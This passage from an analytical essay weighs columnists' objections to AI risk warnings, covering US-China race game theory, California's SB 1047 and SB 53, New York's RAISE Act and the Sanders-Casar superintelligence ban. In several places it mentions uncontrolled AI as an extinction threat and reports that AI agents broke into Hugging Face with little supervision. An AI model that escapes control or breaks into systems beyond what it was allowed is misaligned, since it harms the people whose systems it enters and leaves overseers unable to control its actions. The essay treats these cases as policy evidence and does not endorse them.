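Her cases also differ from the AI warnings because they mostly concern harm to children from media, such as addiction or aggression, rather than human extinction. She noted that moral panics usually focus on people without much power, while the critics consider themselves immune. But the people who warn of extinction by AI expect to die with everyone else, and some of them built the technology. The conservative commentator Josh Hammer (2026), in *A.I. moral panic demands leadership, not pandering*, found it unusual for industry leaders to fan a moral panic "ignited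 by their own product". He was right that this is unusual, which weakens the comparison with earlier panics.

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst who favours light regulation, has done much to popularise the word "technopanic". In a 2013 law journal article he defined it as an intense public, political and academic response to new media or technologies. A response can fit this definition without being mistaken. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley applied the word to AI in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024) and wrote that it "does not mean that the underlying technologies are harmless".

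They listed four signs of technopanic in a piece of writing: quasi-religious language about the end times, repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls, and a failure to consider trade-offs. One of their examples was Peggy Noonan, the *Wall Street Journal* columnist who wanted a pause of several years. Failing to consider trade-offs is a real fault in an argument, but the other three signs are poor guides to whether a warning is true. After 1945, serious people wrote about nuclear weapons in apocalyptic terms and called for world government, and the weapons really could destroy their cities.

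Orben herself did not think that past panics justify ignoring the next one. She wrote that harmful technologies might not exist yet, but that it was "just a matter of time" until someone invented them. She rejected the precautionary principle, under which a company must prove its product harmless before selling it, as too extreme. But she also drew on David Collingridge's 1980 argument that by the time a technology's harms are obvious, society depends on it too heavily to control it cheaply. She suggested that governments act early on incomplete evidence and correct their policies as they learn from the results.

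## Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

A government that acts early on AI can restrain only the companies within its reach. Many sceptical columnists therefore object that if America slows down, China will not. They argue that a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger from American AI, so America should race rather than hold back alone. Hot Air's *Socialists Are the New Luddites* (2025), a post on a conservative website, makes this argument bluntly by comparing AI to the nuclear arms race, in which nobody liked building weapons that could destroy the world, but "not doing so could be even worse".

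### Cowen's columns from 2023 to 2026

Tyler Cowen has argued since the pause letter that slowing down could hand the lead to China. In April 2023 he listed damage to national security among the drawbacks of a pause. Niall Ferguson's column that month, which BusinessWorld carried, quotes Cowen asking, if American companies paused, "who's to say that Chinese companies will?" China was then one of several worries for Cowen, along with the effects on allies and small firms.

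On 15 March 2026 The Free Press published Cowen's column "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", warning in a summary under the headline that the government is tempted to put the brakes on AI but "our enemies won't". According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), Cowen argued that America would lose the race if it either slowed its AI companies or nationalised them. He argued that governments have a poor record with advanced software, and that private companies built the strongest models even in China. He accepted that AI helps with cyberattacks, surveillance and the design of biological weapons, but he thought that great powers always compete over military technology, and that space weapons and hypersonic missiles would pose comparable threats without AI.

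Cowen's comparison is with weapons that people aim at other people. It is a reasonable answer to people who fear what an enemy would do with AI, but it doesn't address the fear that nobody will be able to control it. His case against nationalisation doesn't rule out a joint limit, since private companies in both countries could obey one.

Cowen saw danger in an American lead too. In the column's closing passage, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he wrote that the biggest risk was that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself", citing the Vietnam War. He wanted to combine technological acceleration with some of the anti-war scepticism of the 1960s. That risk weakens the claim that a Chinese lead would be much worse, because the difference depends partly on how America behaves when nobody can restrain it. He also had a cultural reason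 to want America ahead. A month earlier, he told Sullivan and Finer (2026), in *AI With a Western Soul*, that the smartest AIs are "very western", and that this was arguably the biggest soft power win in history.

### Lowry and the Washington Examiner

Rich Lowry relied on the argument more heavily. After Senator Bernie Sanders opposed new data centres, Lowry (2025) argued in *The Bernie Sanders Plan to Sabotage the Future* that technology races tend to be winner-take-all, because the leading company earns the revenue that pays for the next round of research. He also cited Germany's Blitzkrieg, which succeeded because the army had combined fast vehicles with radio, and the air assault of 1940, which Britain survived with the help of radar. If America stopped, he wrote, China and others would "continue to sprint ahead".

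His examples show that a technical lead can decide a battle. But radar had no goals of its own, and he did not discuss whether anyone would control the AI built by the winner of the race. He also weakened his case by predicting that American companies would build their data centres abroad if they could not build them at home. America would then lose jobs and some control over the sites, but much less of its lead.

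Two writers in the *Washington Examiner* took the same side after the insider warnings of September 2026. Doescher (2026) reversed the doomers' fear in her headline, *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*. Laffin (2026), in *America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to*, argued that Americans no longer share the morality that regulation requires, so the realistic path is to "beat China and pray that catastrophes are small". Laffin's advice makes sense only if the catastrophes can be small, which doomers deny.

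### The choice as a game

To assess the argument with numbers, suppose that America and China each choose whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. Leading is worth 10 points to a country, a tie 5, and trailing 0. Each cell gives America's points first and China's second.

| Only the lead matters | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America slows** | 5, 5 | 0, 10 |
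| **America races** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

If only the lead is at stake, the columnists are right, because racing is better for America whatever China does. If China slows, America gets 10 points by racing and 5 by slowing. If China races, America gets 5 by racing and nothing by slowing. Racing is also better for China whatever America does.

Suppose that an uncontrolled AI could kill everyone in both countries, and that each government counts this as a loss of 100 points. Suppose also that the chance of this happening is 5 per cent if both slow, 20 per cent if one races and 22 per cent if both race. A second racer adds little to the risk because one uncontrolled AI is enough to kill everyone. Subtracting each cell's expected loss from its payoffs gives a different game.

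| An uncontrolled AI would kill both | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America slows** | 0, 0 | −20, −10 |
| **America races** | −10, −20 | −17, −17 |

If both countries are slowing down, neither gains by starting to race, since that would take it from 0 to −10. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, but so is mutual racing, because a country that slows down alone goes from −17 to −20. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each side will hold back if it is sure enough that the other will.

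The columnists' objection to slowing down alone holds even if AI is very dangerous, but their objection to slowing down together depends on rejecting the doom argument or thinking doom very unlikely. With these numbers, America gains 5 points by racing after China has slowed, which is worthwhile only if racing raises the chance of catastrophe by less than five percentage points. That threshold assumes extinction is ten times as bad as trailing China, and it falls to half a percentage point if extinction is a hundred times as bad. A columnist could justify more risk by treating Chinese dominance as closer to extinction in severity. If extinction were only twice as bad, the threshold would be 25 percentage points.

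*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* disputes that last judgement, arguing that a government's authoritarianism is an internal matter and doesn't make it a threat to other countries. That is too generous, since a government that faces few checks at home may also face few when it wants to coerce a neighbour. But Bauschard (2026) raised a harder question for the columnists in *The Race to What?*: why assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and every other source of national strength?

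In *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, a *New York Times* column, Friedman imagined a reader calling him crazy and insisting that America must beat China to superintelligence. He argued that if neither country can trust products containing the other's AI, trade between them will shrink until America sells only soybeans and China only soy sauce. If both countries stood to lose enough trade, joint rules could be worthwhile even to someone who puts the risk of extinction at zero.

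### How far behind is China?

The value of racing also depends on how close the race is, which varies with the measure used. Castillo and Chan (2026) wrote in the Associated Press report *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* that Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. That fits poorly with Lowry's winner-take-all theory, because American companies had by then had almost four years to build on ChatGPT's revenue and fame. But comparisons of published models can understate the American lead, since US labs have kept some of their strongest systems from the public.

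Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, put America's lead in research at a few months and its advantage in computing power at about nine to one. The computing advantage should last longer. If China's supply of AI computing power doubled every year and America's stood still, China would need just over three years to catch up. At the current ratio, America could run about nine copies of a model for each copy of an equally good model that China could run.

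Parrack concluded that America can accept the risks of "pacing", by which he means running AI research below full speed while continuing to put AI to use. He assumed the safety benefits and considered only national security. His conclusion is convincing if AI improves steadily, but less so if AI systems start designing much better successors, which is when people who fear doom most want to slow down. A rival doing research at full speed might then get more out of a few chips than America gets out of many.

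The research lead alone would allow little extra time. Scott Alexander's "surgical pause" could last only as long as that lead, a few months. A country with a four-month lead that worked at half speed instead would stay ahead for eight months, but would gain the same four extra months for safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hoped for an extra year or two. America could gain that much time without falling behind only if China also slowed or computing power matters as much as Parrack thinks.

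Losing the research lead might matter less than the columnists suppose. According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, AI is important, but being first probably would not bring a lasting monopoly because Chinese labs are close enough to follow. America's monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. If a lead is brief, it is worth fewer than 10 points, and less danger is needed to justify slowing down.

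Hal Brands, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, fears a Chinese lead but is open to slowing down. In *Why the US Is Falling Behind in the AI Power Race*, he criticised President Trump for giving China access to chips it needs, and noted that even Chinese companies admit American export controls have slowed them. In *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, published by AEI in September 2026, he made an American slowdown conditional on Chinese restraint. A columnist who worries mainly about China has at least as much reason to oppose selling it chips as to oppose a joint slowdown.

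### What Beijing has said

America and China will both keep holding back only if both governments believe that AI endangers them. If China's leaders think that only the lead matters, they will race, and America will then do better by racing too, however dangerous Americans believe AI to be. This is a better argument for the sceptics than the general claim that China can't be trusted, though official Chinese statements give it mixed support.

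On 14 September 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) presents this as a response to that weekend's calls for a slowdown by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. But Amodei had also called for America to keep restricting chip sales to China, so it isn't clear whether Guo was rejecting the warning about AI or the attempt to keep China behind. The state-run *Global Times* also dismissed Amodei's essay.

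Other officials sounded more concerned. Castillo and Chan reported that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had called for faster work on a system for "preventing and managing AI security risks", and that Xi Jinping wanted a global framework for governing AI. "Security risks" can include an AI that escapes human control, but also foreign spying and ordinary cybercrime. These statements show that Beijing is willing to discuss rules, but they don't show how much it would slow AI development to get them.

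The economist Wu Ge argued in the Chinese financial outlet Caixin on 28 September that great powers explore a new technology separately, then compete, then escalate, and reach stable cooperation only once the risk passes some threshold. He thought AI was still at an early stage. His pattern fits the second table, since countries have little reason to cooperate until they believe in the danger. If the first unmistakable proof of that danger would be fatal, cooperation would come too late, but incidents such as the Hugging Face breach might persuade governments before then.

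Some critics deny that China would keep racing if America slowed down. Alvin Wang Graylin, Lindsay's guest in *The Myth of the AI Race*, called that belief "complete BS". In a Bloomberg column, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) observed that American AI companies cite China as the reason they can't stop, although the fiercest pressure since ChatGPT seems to have come from one another. She has a point about the companies' excuses, but if American companies race mainly against one another, Chinese companies may do the same, which would give them reason to continue whatever America did.

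### Cheating and inspections

Sceptics usually reply to proposals for a joint slowdown by saying that China would sign and then cheat. Their best precedent, which Ferguson also cited in his 2023 column, is the Soviet Union's breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

The precedent is less decisive than it looks, because that convention had no system of inspections. It also differs from the second table, where a country that cheats endangers itself, because a government that builds biological weapons expects to control them. A government would still be tempted to cheat if it trusted its own engineers and thought only foreigners would lose control of their AI.

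America also doesn't need to be certain that China will comply. With the numbers in the second table, slowing down is the better choice as long as the chance that China races is below about 77 per cent. The threshold falls if the danger is smaller. When racing alone adds less than five points to the risk, racing is the better choice even if America fully trusts China.

Inspections could make cheating harder to hide. Governments could count advanced chips and look for the large data centres that frontier training requires, which are more conspicuous than a germ laboratory. Parrack's kind of pacing would be harder to check, because chips in use could be either serving customers or training a new model. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic has committed to this, but getting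 outside evaluators into a Chinese lab, or Chinese experts into an American one, would be far harder because both governments would worry about losing military and commercial secrets.

Political preparation for a slowdown had made little progress by the autumn of 2026. IFP, a Washington think tank, noted that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government in July to build the capacity to pace AI development internationally. IFP recommended using talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to check compliance. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, thought that neither country was ready to slow down but that they had plenty to discuss. In June, Ferguson described "two barely controlled AI races" in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) and saw little sign of an arms control agreement.

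The terms of a deal matter as much as the inspections. Amodei wanted China to cooperate while America kept its lead, but Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argued that China will not accept permanent second place. In the game, an agreement that preserved America's lead might give China 2 points for the race instead of 5. China would then gain 8 points by breaking the deal, and would keep it only if it thought that racing alone added more than eight percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Salib proposes that America threaten to throttle China's progress in order to win a mutual deal. The threat could reduce what China expects to gain by racing, but it could also persuade Beijing that talk of shared danger is a cover for keeping China behind.

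## Why did free-market columnists oppose SB 1047 and later frontier AI bills?

A joint slowdown with China was still only a proposal in late 2026, but American legislators had been writing laws for frontier models since 2024. The first such bill to reach a governor was California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. Free-market writers attacked it much as they had attacked the pause letter, and readers can check most of their claims against the bill's text.

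### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature passed the bill in late August 2024. The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered only models that took more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and more than $100 million of computing power to train. It also covered companies that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning someone else's covered model (training it further on new data) if they used at least 3 × 10^25 calculations. From 2027 a state agency would set the calculation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

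The purpose was to prevent "critical harm", which meant:

- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from an AI that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a serious crime for a person
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

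Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol with any trade secrets blacked out. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would also have needed a yearly independent audit from 2026, and would have had to report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours.

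The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, or 30 per cent for a later violation, plus any damages. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. Employees could ask a court to stop retaliation for reporting problems, but the bill gave other members of the public no new right to sue.

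### The objections and the text

Steven Greenhut, a columnist for southern California's *Orange County Register*, made most of the objections to the bill in a September 2024 column, which Reason also ran as *California Lawmakers Think They Can Outsmart AI*. He doubted that legislators could prevent unforeseen harms from a technology they barely understood. In the version published by the R Street Institute, *Lawmakers think they are smart enough to control AI*, he quoted an Assembly member who admitted knowing "very little" about AI before voting for the bill. Greenhut expected start-ups to suffer because they lack lawyers, and thought AI companies could easily move to Austin or Seattle. He told readers that he works for R Street, a free-market think tank, and that it had asked the governor to veto the bill.

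Two newsletter writers, Will Rinehart and Dean Ball, supplied much of the detail in the case against SB 1047. Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, objected in *The Dispatch* that California was doing the federal government's job. Ball had attacked the bill in April, in an email that Tyler Cowen published on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024). Ball wrote that developers would have to guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that their models had no hazardous capability. He asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple under such a rule. He also thought the bill could make it nearly impossible to publish the strongest models as open-source, or open-weight.

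The table compares these claims, and one of Cowen's, with the bill that legislators passed.

| Claim | Final text | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|
| It would hurt start-ups | Covered only models costing over $100 million to train or $10 million to fine-tune | Not directly, though start-ups that build on open models might have had fewer to choose from |
| It would end open-weight models | Developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, but had to guard against dangerous modified versions too | Only for models that could help cause a catastrophe |
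| It would punish developers for users' acts | Developers had to take reasonable care, and did not answer for information people could easily find elsewhere | Partly, since a user's crime could expose a developer's carelessness |
| It dealt with imagined harms | Covered mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million | Nobody had used AI to cause mass casualties, but the aim was to prevent the first case |
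| It would drive firms out of California | Had no exemption for developers based elsewhere | Doubtful, because moving away would not have ended the duties |
| It would require pre-approval | Developers judged the risk themselves | No |

Greenhut's claim about start-ups would have been fairer in the spring. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 16 April, had no cost threshold and covered any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, as well as any other model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much computing power in 2024. As chips got cheaper and training methods improved, ordinary start-ups would have built models that the bill covered. The later $100 million threshold largely solved this problem, but Greenhut repeated the objection in September without mentioning it.

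He also made the bill look milder than it was by mistakenly telling readers that amendments had removed provisions exposing AI companies to lawsuits by the attorney general. Legislators had only narrowed those provisions, reserving the largest penalties for violations that did harm or threatened it imminently.

The bill's treatment of open-weight models changed too. The April definition of a full shutdown was vague and could be read to include copies on other people's computers, while the final one covered only copies under the developer's control. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener cited such amendments, and the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, as proof that he had listened to open-source developers. Publishing a dangerous model would still have been legally risky, because people can strip the safeguards from a downloaded copy and the developer can't recall it. A supporter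 of the bill would say that this is why some models should not be open.

Ball's account of liability was exaggerated even in April. He suggested that using GPT-4 to write a phishing email to a water treatment plant might count as a hazardous use, but outside estimates put GPT-4 well below the bill's threshold of 10^26 calculations. He also said the bill concerned AI crimes causing "tens of millions" in damage, when the April text set the figure at $500 million. Developers did not have to guarantee that a model was harmless, either. Those who could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability qualified for an exemption, and the rest could still train their models if they took precautions and no unreasonable risk remained. Ball was right about the perjury provision, which legislators later removed.

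Nathan Calvin, who helped shape SB 1047, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the common law has no exception for harm caused by a computer, so victims could already sue a careless developer. The bill would have let the state act before anyone was harmed, and specified what courts should consider when deciding whether a developer had been careful.

Greenhut's objection about companies leaving California conflicts with another of his arguments. He wrote after the veto that SB 1047 would have become the de facto national standard. If so, a company that moved to Austin would have gained little, because it would still have wanted Californian customers. Rules can make a state less attractive in other ways, for example by convincing executives that more rules will follow, but Greenhut gave no evidence that SB 1047 would have done so.

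### Were the harms imaginary?

Greenhut quoted R Street's letter to the governor, which correctly said that nobody had misused an AI model to cause mass casualties and called the harms "theoretical" for that reason. Supporters answered with expert opinion. A commentary published by CalMatters (2024) called the harms "real possibilities" and noted that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had endorsed the bill. Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* mentions letters of support from more than 100 current and former employees of five leading AI companies.

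Ball had said in April that the bill was written for a small group who feared extinction. He was partly right about the motive. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) begins with a letter from AI company employees who list human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI. But the bill also covered terrorists and hackers, so people who rejected every premise of the doom argument could have supported it.

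Greenhut took his alternative from his colleague Adam Thierer, who wanted laws to address "real-world outputs" rather than a system's capabilities. This approach has the same weakness as Michael Lind's preference for existing law, because courts would act too late if an AI helped someone release a virus.

In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, Ball conceded that if AI were about to become as dangerous as the bill's supporters feared, something like SB 1047 would be "among the lightest touch ways" of preventing foreseeable harm. But he didn't believe this was the case in 2024, and he thought policy should respond to known facts, not to anyone's guesses, including Cowen's. He promised to change his mind if new evidence appeared.

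Waiting for evidence is reasonable as long as it arrives before the catastrophe. Some evidence came in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face. They did on a small scale what the bill's third category describes, acting with little supervision and doing something that would be a crime for a person, though the damage was nowhere near $500 million. Waiting for this evidence would have delayed legislation by two years, which matters only if companies needed that time to prepare.

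### Cowen and the pre-approval claim

In his May 2024 Bloomberg column, which The Irish Times also carried, Cowen wrote that the biggest obstacle to AI development was the hundreds of AI bills pending in the states. He gave the example of a California bill "that would require pre-approval for advanced systems". He also quoted the sentence in *The death of the AI safety movement?*, a post on his blog, Marginal Revolution.

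Cowen didn't name the bill, but he almost certainly meant SB 1047, since he had published Ball's attack on it the month before. Legislators were still amending it. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) shows an amendment in May and five more between June and August.

The April text contained no approval step. Developers decided for themselves whether a model qualified for the exemption and sent the state a certificate explaining why. A company that decided this only after testing a finished model could file the certificate up to 30 days after putting the model into use. A new state office would have reviewed yearly reports, issued guidance and advised the attorney general, but its duties did not include licensing models. The final text also left the decision to developers. Cowen's description was therefore wrong, unless that spring's amendments added an approval step that was gone by August, which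 is very unlikely.

R Street Institute's *New California AI bill threatens to cripple U.S. innovation* similarly described a system based on "requiring permission from the state at every turn". The complaint had some basis, because the April text required developers without an exemption to follow the new office's guidance and barred them from starting training if an unreasonable risk remained. A nervous company might well have asked officials for reassurance first. But the state would have had to go to court to stop a model under SB 1047, whereas a regulator with pre-approval power can stop one by not approving it.

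### The governor's reasons

Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, without considering whether the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

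Greenhut, in *Newsom Intelligently Wields Veto Pen*, welcomed the veto and thought the governor seemed to recognise that laws should focus on demonstrable harm. But Newsom did not go that far. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. He also allowed that a California-only law might be justified.

Wiener complained in a California State Senate press release that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He had a point. Newsom's objection to the size threshold was almost the opposite of the columnists' objection, because a law that covered small, specialised models would have reached the start-ups that the columnists wanted to protect.

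### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes it as the first enforceable framework in the United States for the most advanced AI systems. Legislators kept the threshold of 10^26 calculations but reserved the heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must publish their safety standards and the results of their risk assessments, and report serious incidents to the state. The law omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement, compulsory audits and ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

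The change won over some free-market critics. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the think tank that publishes *Reason*, calls SB 53 a better first step than the "heavy-handed" SB 1047 and suggests that it could serve as a model for other states. It praises the law for dealing with demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. But SB 53 also concerns harms that had never happened. According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* (2025), the law defines a catastrophic risk as one of serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion of damage. SB 53 differed from SB 1047 in how much developers had to do about such harms, which suggests that the critics had objected more to the burden than to the speculation.

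The Foundation also worried, more practically, that quarterly risk summaries would become box-ticking and that a fixed threshold would go out of date. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every 16 months, then after four years developers could match a model trained with 10^26 calculations using an eighth as many, and escape the law. That is a good criticism, but it supports updating the law, and perhaps covering more models.

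Greenhut's views changed less. In *Newsom Goes Easy on AI — for Now*, he called SB 1047 "a convoluted mess" and did not mention SB 53, which Newsom had just signed. He accepted SB 243, a law on chatbots, as mostly reasonable because it dealt with obvious harms to children. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* still criticised laws "based on fear of the unseen".

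New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The Reason Foundation objected that it reached further than SB 53, because it covered some smaller models that cost as little as $5 million to build. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The changes partly met the Foundation's main request, that states use the same definitions.

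SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still based in San Francisco that autumn. This is slight evidence against the prediction that regulation would drive AI companies away, but SB 53 is so much less demanding than SB 1047 that it hardly tests the prediction. Compliance is unlikely to cost much, because the leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and even $5 million a year would be no more than 1 per cent of revenue for a company above the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

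### The dispute over state laws

Greenhut had quoted Rinehart's argument that if AI models are truly dangerous, regulating them is a job for the federal government. In 2025 some Republicans tried to use federal law to override state AI laws, which is called pre-emption. The House approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May. A five-year compromise failed, and the Senate then voted 99–1 to remove the provision, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*.

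The libertarian magazine *Reason* supported pre-emption, even though libertarians often like to see states try different policies. *Strangling AI, One State at a Time* (Nicastro, 2025) quoted Neil Chilson's answer that a state policy stops being an experiment "once the fumes escape the hood", meaning that one state's AI rules affect everyone. In December, *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (Reason, 2025) added that 38 states had passed about 100 AI measures, and that large companies could afford to comply with them all while start-ups could not. It suggested that policymakers hoping to rein in big technology companies should consider why Anthropic was calling for regulation.

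A hundred different measures are a burden, but the frontier laws are a small part of it. A start-up with ten employees may have to learn several states' rules on hiring software or chatbots, but it won't train a model with 10^26 calculations or earn $500 million. Congress could relieve it of that burden without changing SB 53.

The argument that regulation belongs in Washington also depends on Congress acting. After the veto, Wiener complained of Congress's "continuing paralysis" over technology. The moratorium's supporters said it would give Congress time to write national rules, but in the meantime developers would have faced neither state nor federal ones. In May 2024 Cowen noted that earlier rushes of state bills had typically led to coordinated and less onerous federal rules, but he was unsure whether a good law would follow this time. By December 2025 even *Reason* called such a law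 unlikely to pass the current Congress.

### The Sanders and Casar ban

*Reason* had wanted a light national framework, but the federal bill it criticised in 2026 would outlaw superintelligent AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the bill in September. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that it would also pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules were in place. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines a superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

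Del Schlangen attacked the bill in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI might do* (2026). He focused on its ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to hack into computers. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can already automate research and hack into computers. Schlangen concluded that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw the leading models already in use, and he noted that its criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent.

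This attack is much better founded than most of those on SB 1047, because it relies on the bill's wording and the sponsors' own description of current AI. "Could lead to" is a very loose test, and a ban on possession might reach anyone who keeps a sufficiently capable open-weight model on a computer. Sanders and Casar might reply that they meant the bill to cover today's models because they want to stop today's frontier development, but a pause on training new models would not require making it a crime to possess old ones.

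Schlangen's other complaint is that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This is the old objection about imagined harms, and it had become less persuasive by November 2026. Schlangen himself reported an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. The estimate is evidence that the first trait on the list is real, though not that it will end in disaster.

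People who worry about AI also opposed the Sanders-Casar bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, wrote that the United States needed an AI agency and perhaps a pause lasting years, but that a permanent ban by one country went too far. The bill was more extreme than SB 1047, which some columnists had already called extreme. Under the sponsors' plan, advanced AI development would stop until a new federal body had set up a process for reviewing models, which is much closer to the pre-approval that Cowen had wrongly attributed to SB 1047.

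Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, and he hopes some Republicans would support it. Legislators would first have to define the term. Schlangen says that the existing bill uses it only once and does not define it, and that a law forbidding any use of AI in AI research would stop most of what the leading labs do.

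## Did the sceptics answer the columnists who took the risk seriously?

Critics of SB 1047 could quote from a bill. Columnists who rejected the doom argument itself had no single text to work from, and had to choose whose version to answer, if anyone's. Readers can check whether a columnist engaged with an opponent by asking three questions:

1. Does the columnist name someone who holds the opposing view?
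2. Does the columnist state that person's argument in terms the person would accept?
3. Does the columnist give a reason to doubt a particular premise?

A column that fails this test may still be right about a remedy such as the six-month pause. But someone who reads only columns like that learns little about whether the doom argument is sound.

### Fourteen sceptical columns

The table gives the test results for fourteen columns by writers with a recurring slot, with at least one column from each year from 2023 to 2026. The columnists include free-market writers, technology critics, conservatives and one writer on the left. The sample is not random, and four of the columns are by Cowen. Prominent columns are also easier to find, so the proportions may not hold for sceptical columns in general. "Main target" means the people whose views or conduct the columnist mostly argued against, though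 the columnist may have mentioned others in passing.

| Columnist and outlet | Date | Main target | Premise disputed | What else the columnist offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant, *Los Angeles Times* | March 2023 | OpenAI and its executives | None | Motive, present harms |
| Cowen, Bloomberg | April 2023 | Signatories of the pause letter | None | Harm from the remedy |
| Cowen, Bloomberg | May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton | 3 and 4, in part | History, limits of expertise |
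| Cowen, Bloomberg | June 2023 | Signatories of the extinction statement | None | Political tactics |
| Olson, Bloomberg | June 2023 | Leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI | None | Motive, present harms |
| Malik, *Observer* | November 2023 | People with economic and political power | None | Motive, present harms |
| Kessler, *Wall Street Journal* | 2023 or later | "The digirati" | 1 | Little else |
| Cowen, Bloomberg | May 2024 | The AI safety movement | None directly | Markets, missing models |
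| Greenhut, *Orange County Register* | September 2024 | California's legislators | None | Harm from the remedy |
| Lowry, syndicated | 2025 | Bernie Sanders | None | China |
| Young, *Spectator* | May 2026 | Mo Gawdat | 1, in passing | Motive, history |
| Lowry, syndicated | 2026 | People who fear self-improving AI | 3 and 4 | China |
| Thomas, syndicated | September 2026 | People who predict doomsday | None | History |
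| Hiltzik, *Los Angeles Times* | October 2026 | People who blame the bots for the Hugging Face breach | 2, in part | Present harms |

In nine of the fourteen columns, the writer disputed no premise directly, and none clearly passes all three parts of the test. Rich Lowry came close in 2026. He described the worry about self-improving AI fairly and then gave reasons to doubt premises 3 and 4, but he was answering a general fear more than any one person's case for it. Tyler Cowen named Hinton in May 2023, but he mainly disputed an assumption about AI coordination that he attributed to many critics.

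Andy Kessler attacked premise 1 directly, but he argued against a weak version of the case. In the extract that National Review published, he predicted that "the digirati" would soon declare that machines had passed the Turing test, which checks whether a computer can pass for a human in conversation, and that the era of "superintelligence and sentient computers" had arrived. Few people who fear extinction would accept this as their argument. They worry about what an AI could do, and an AI could do a great deal of damage without being sentient.

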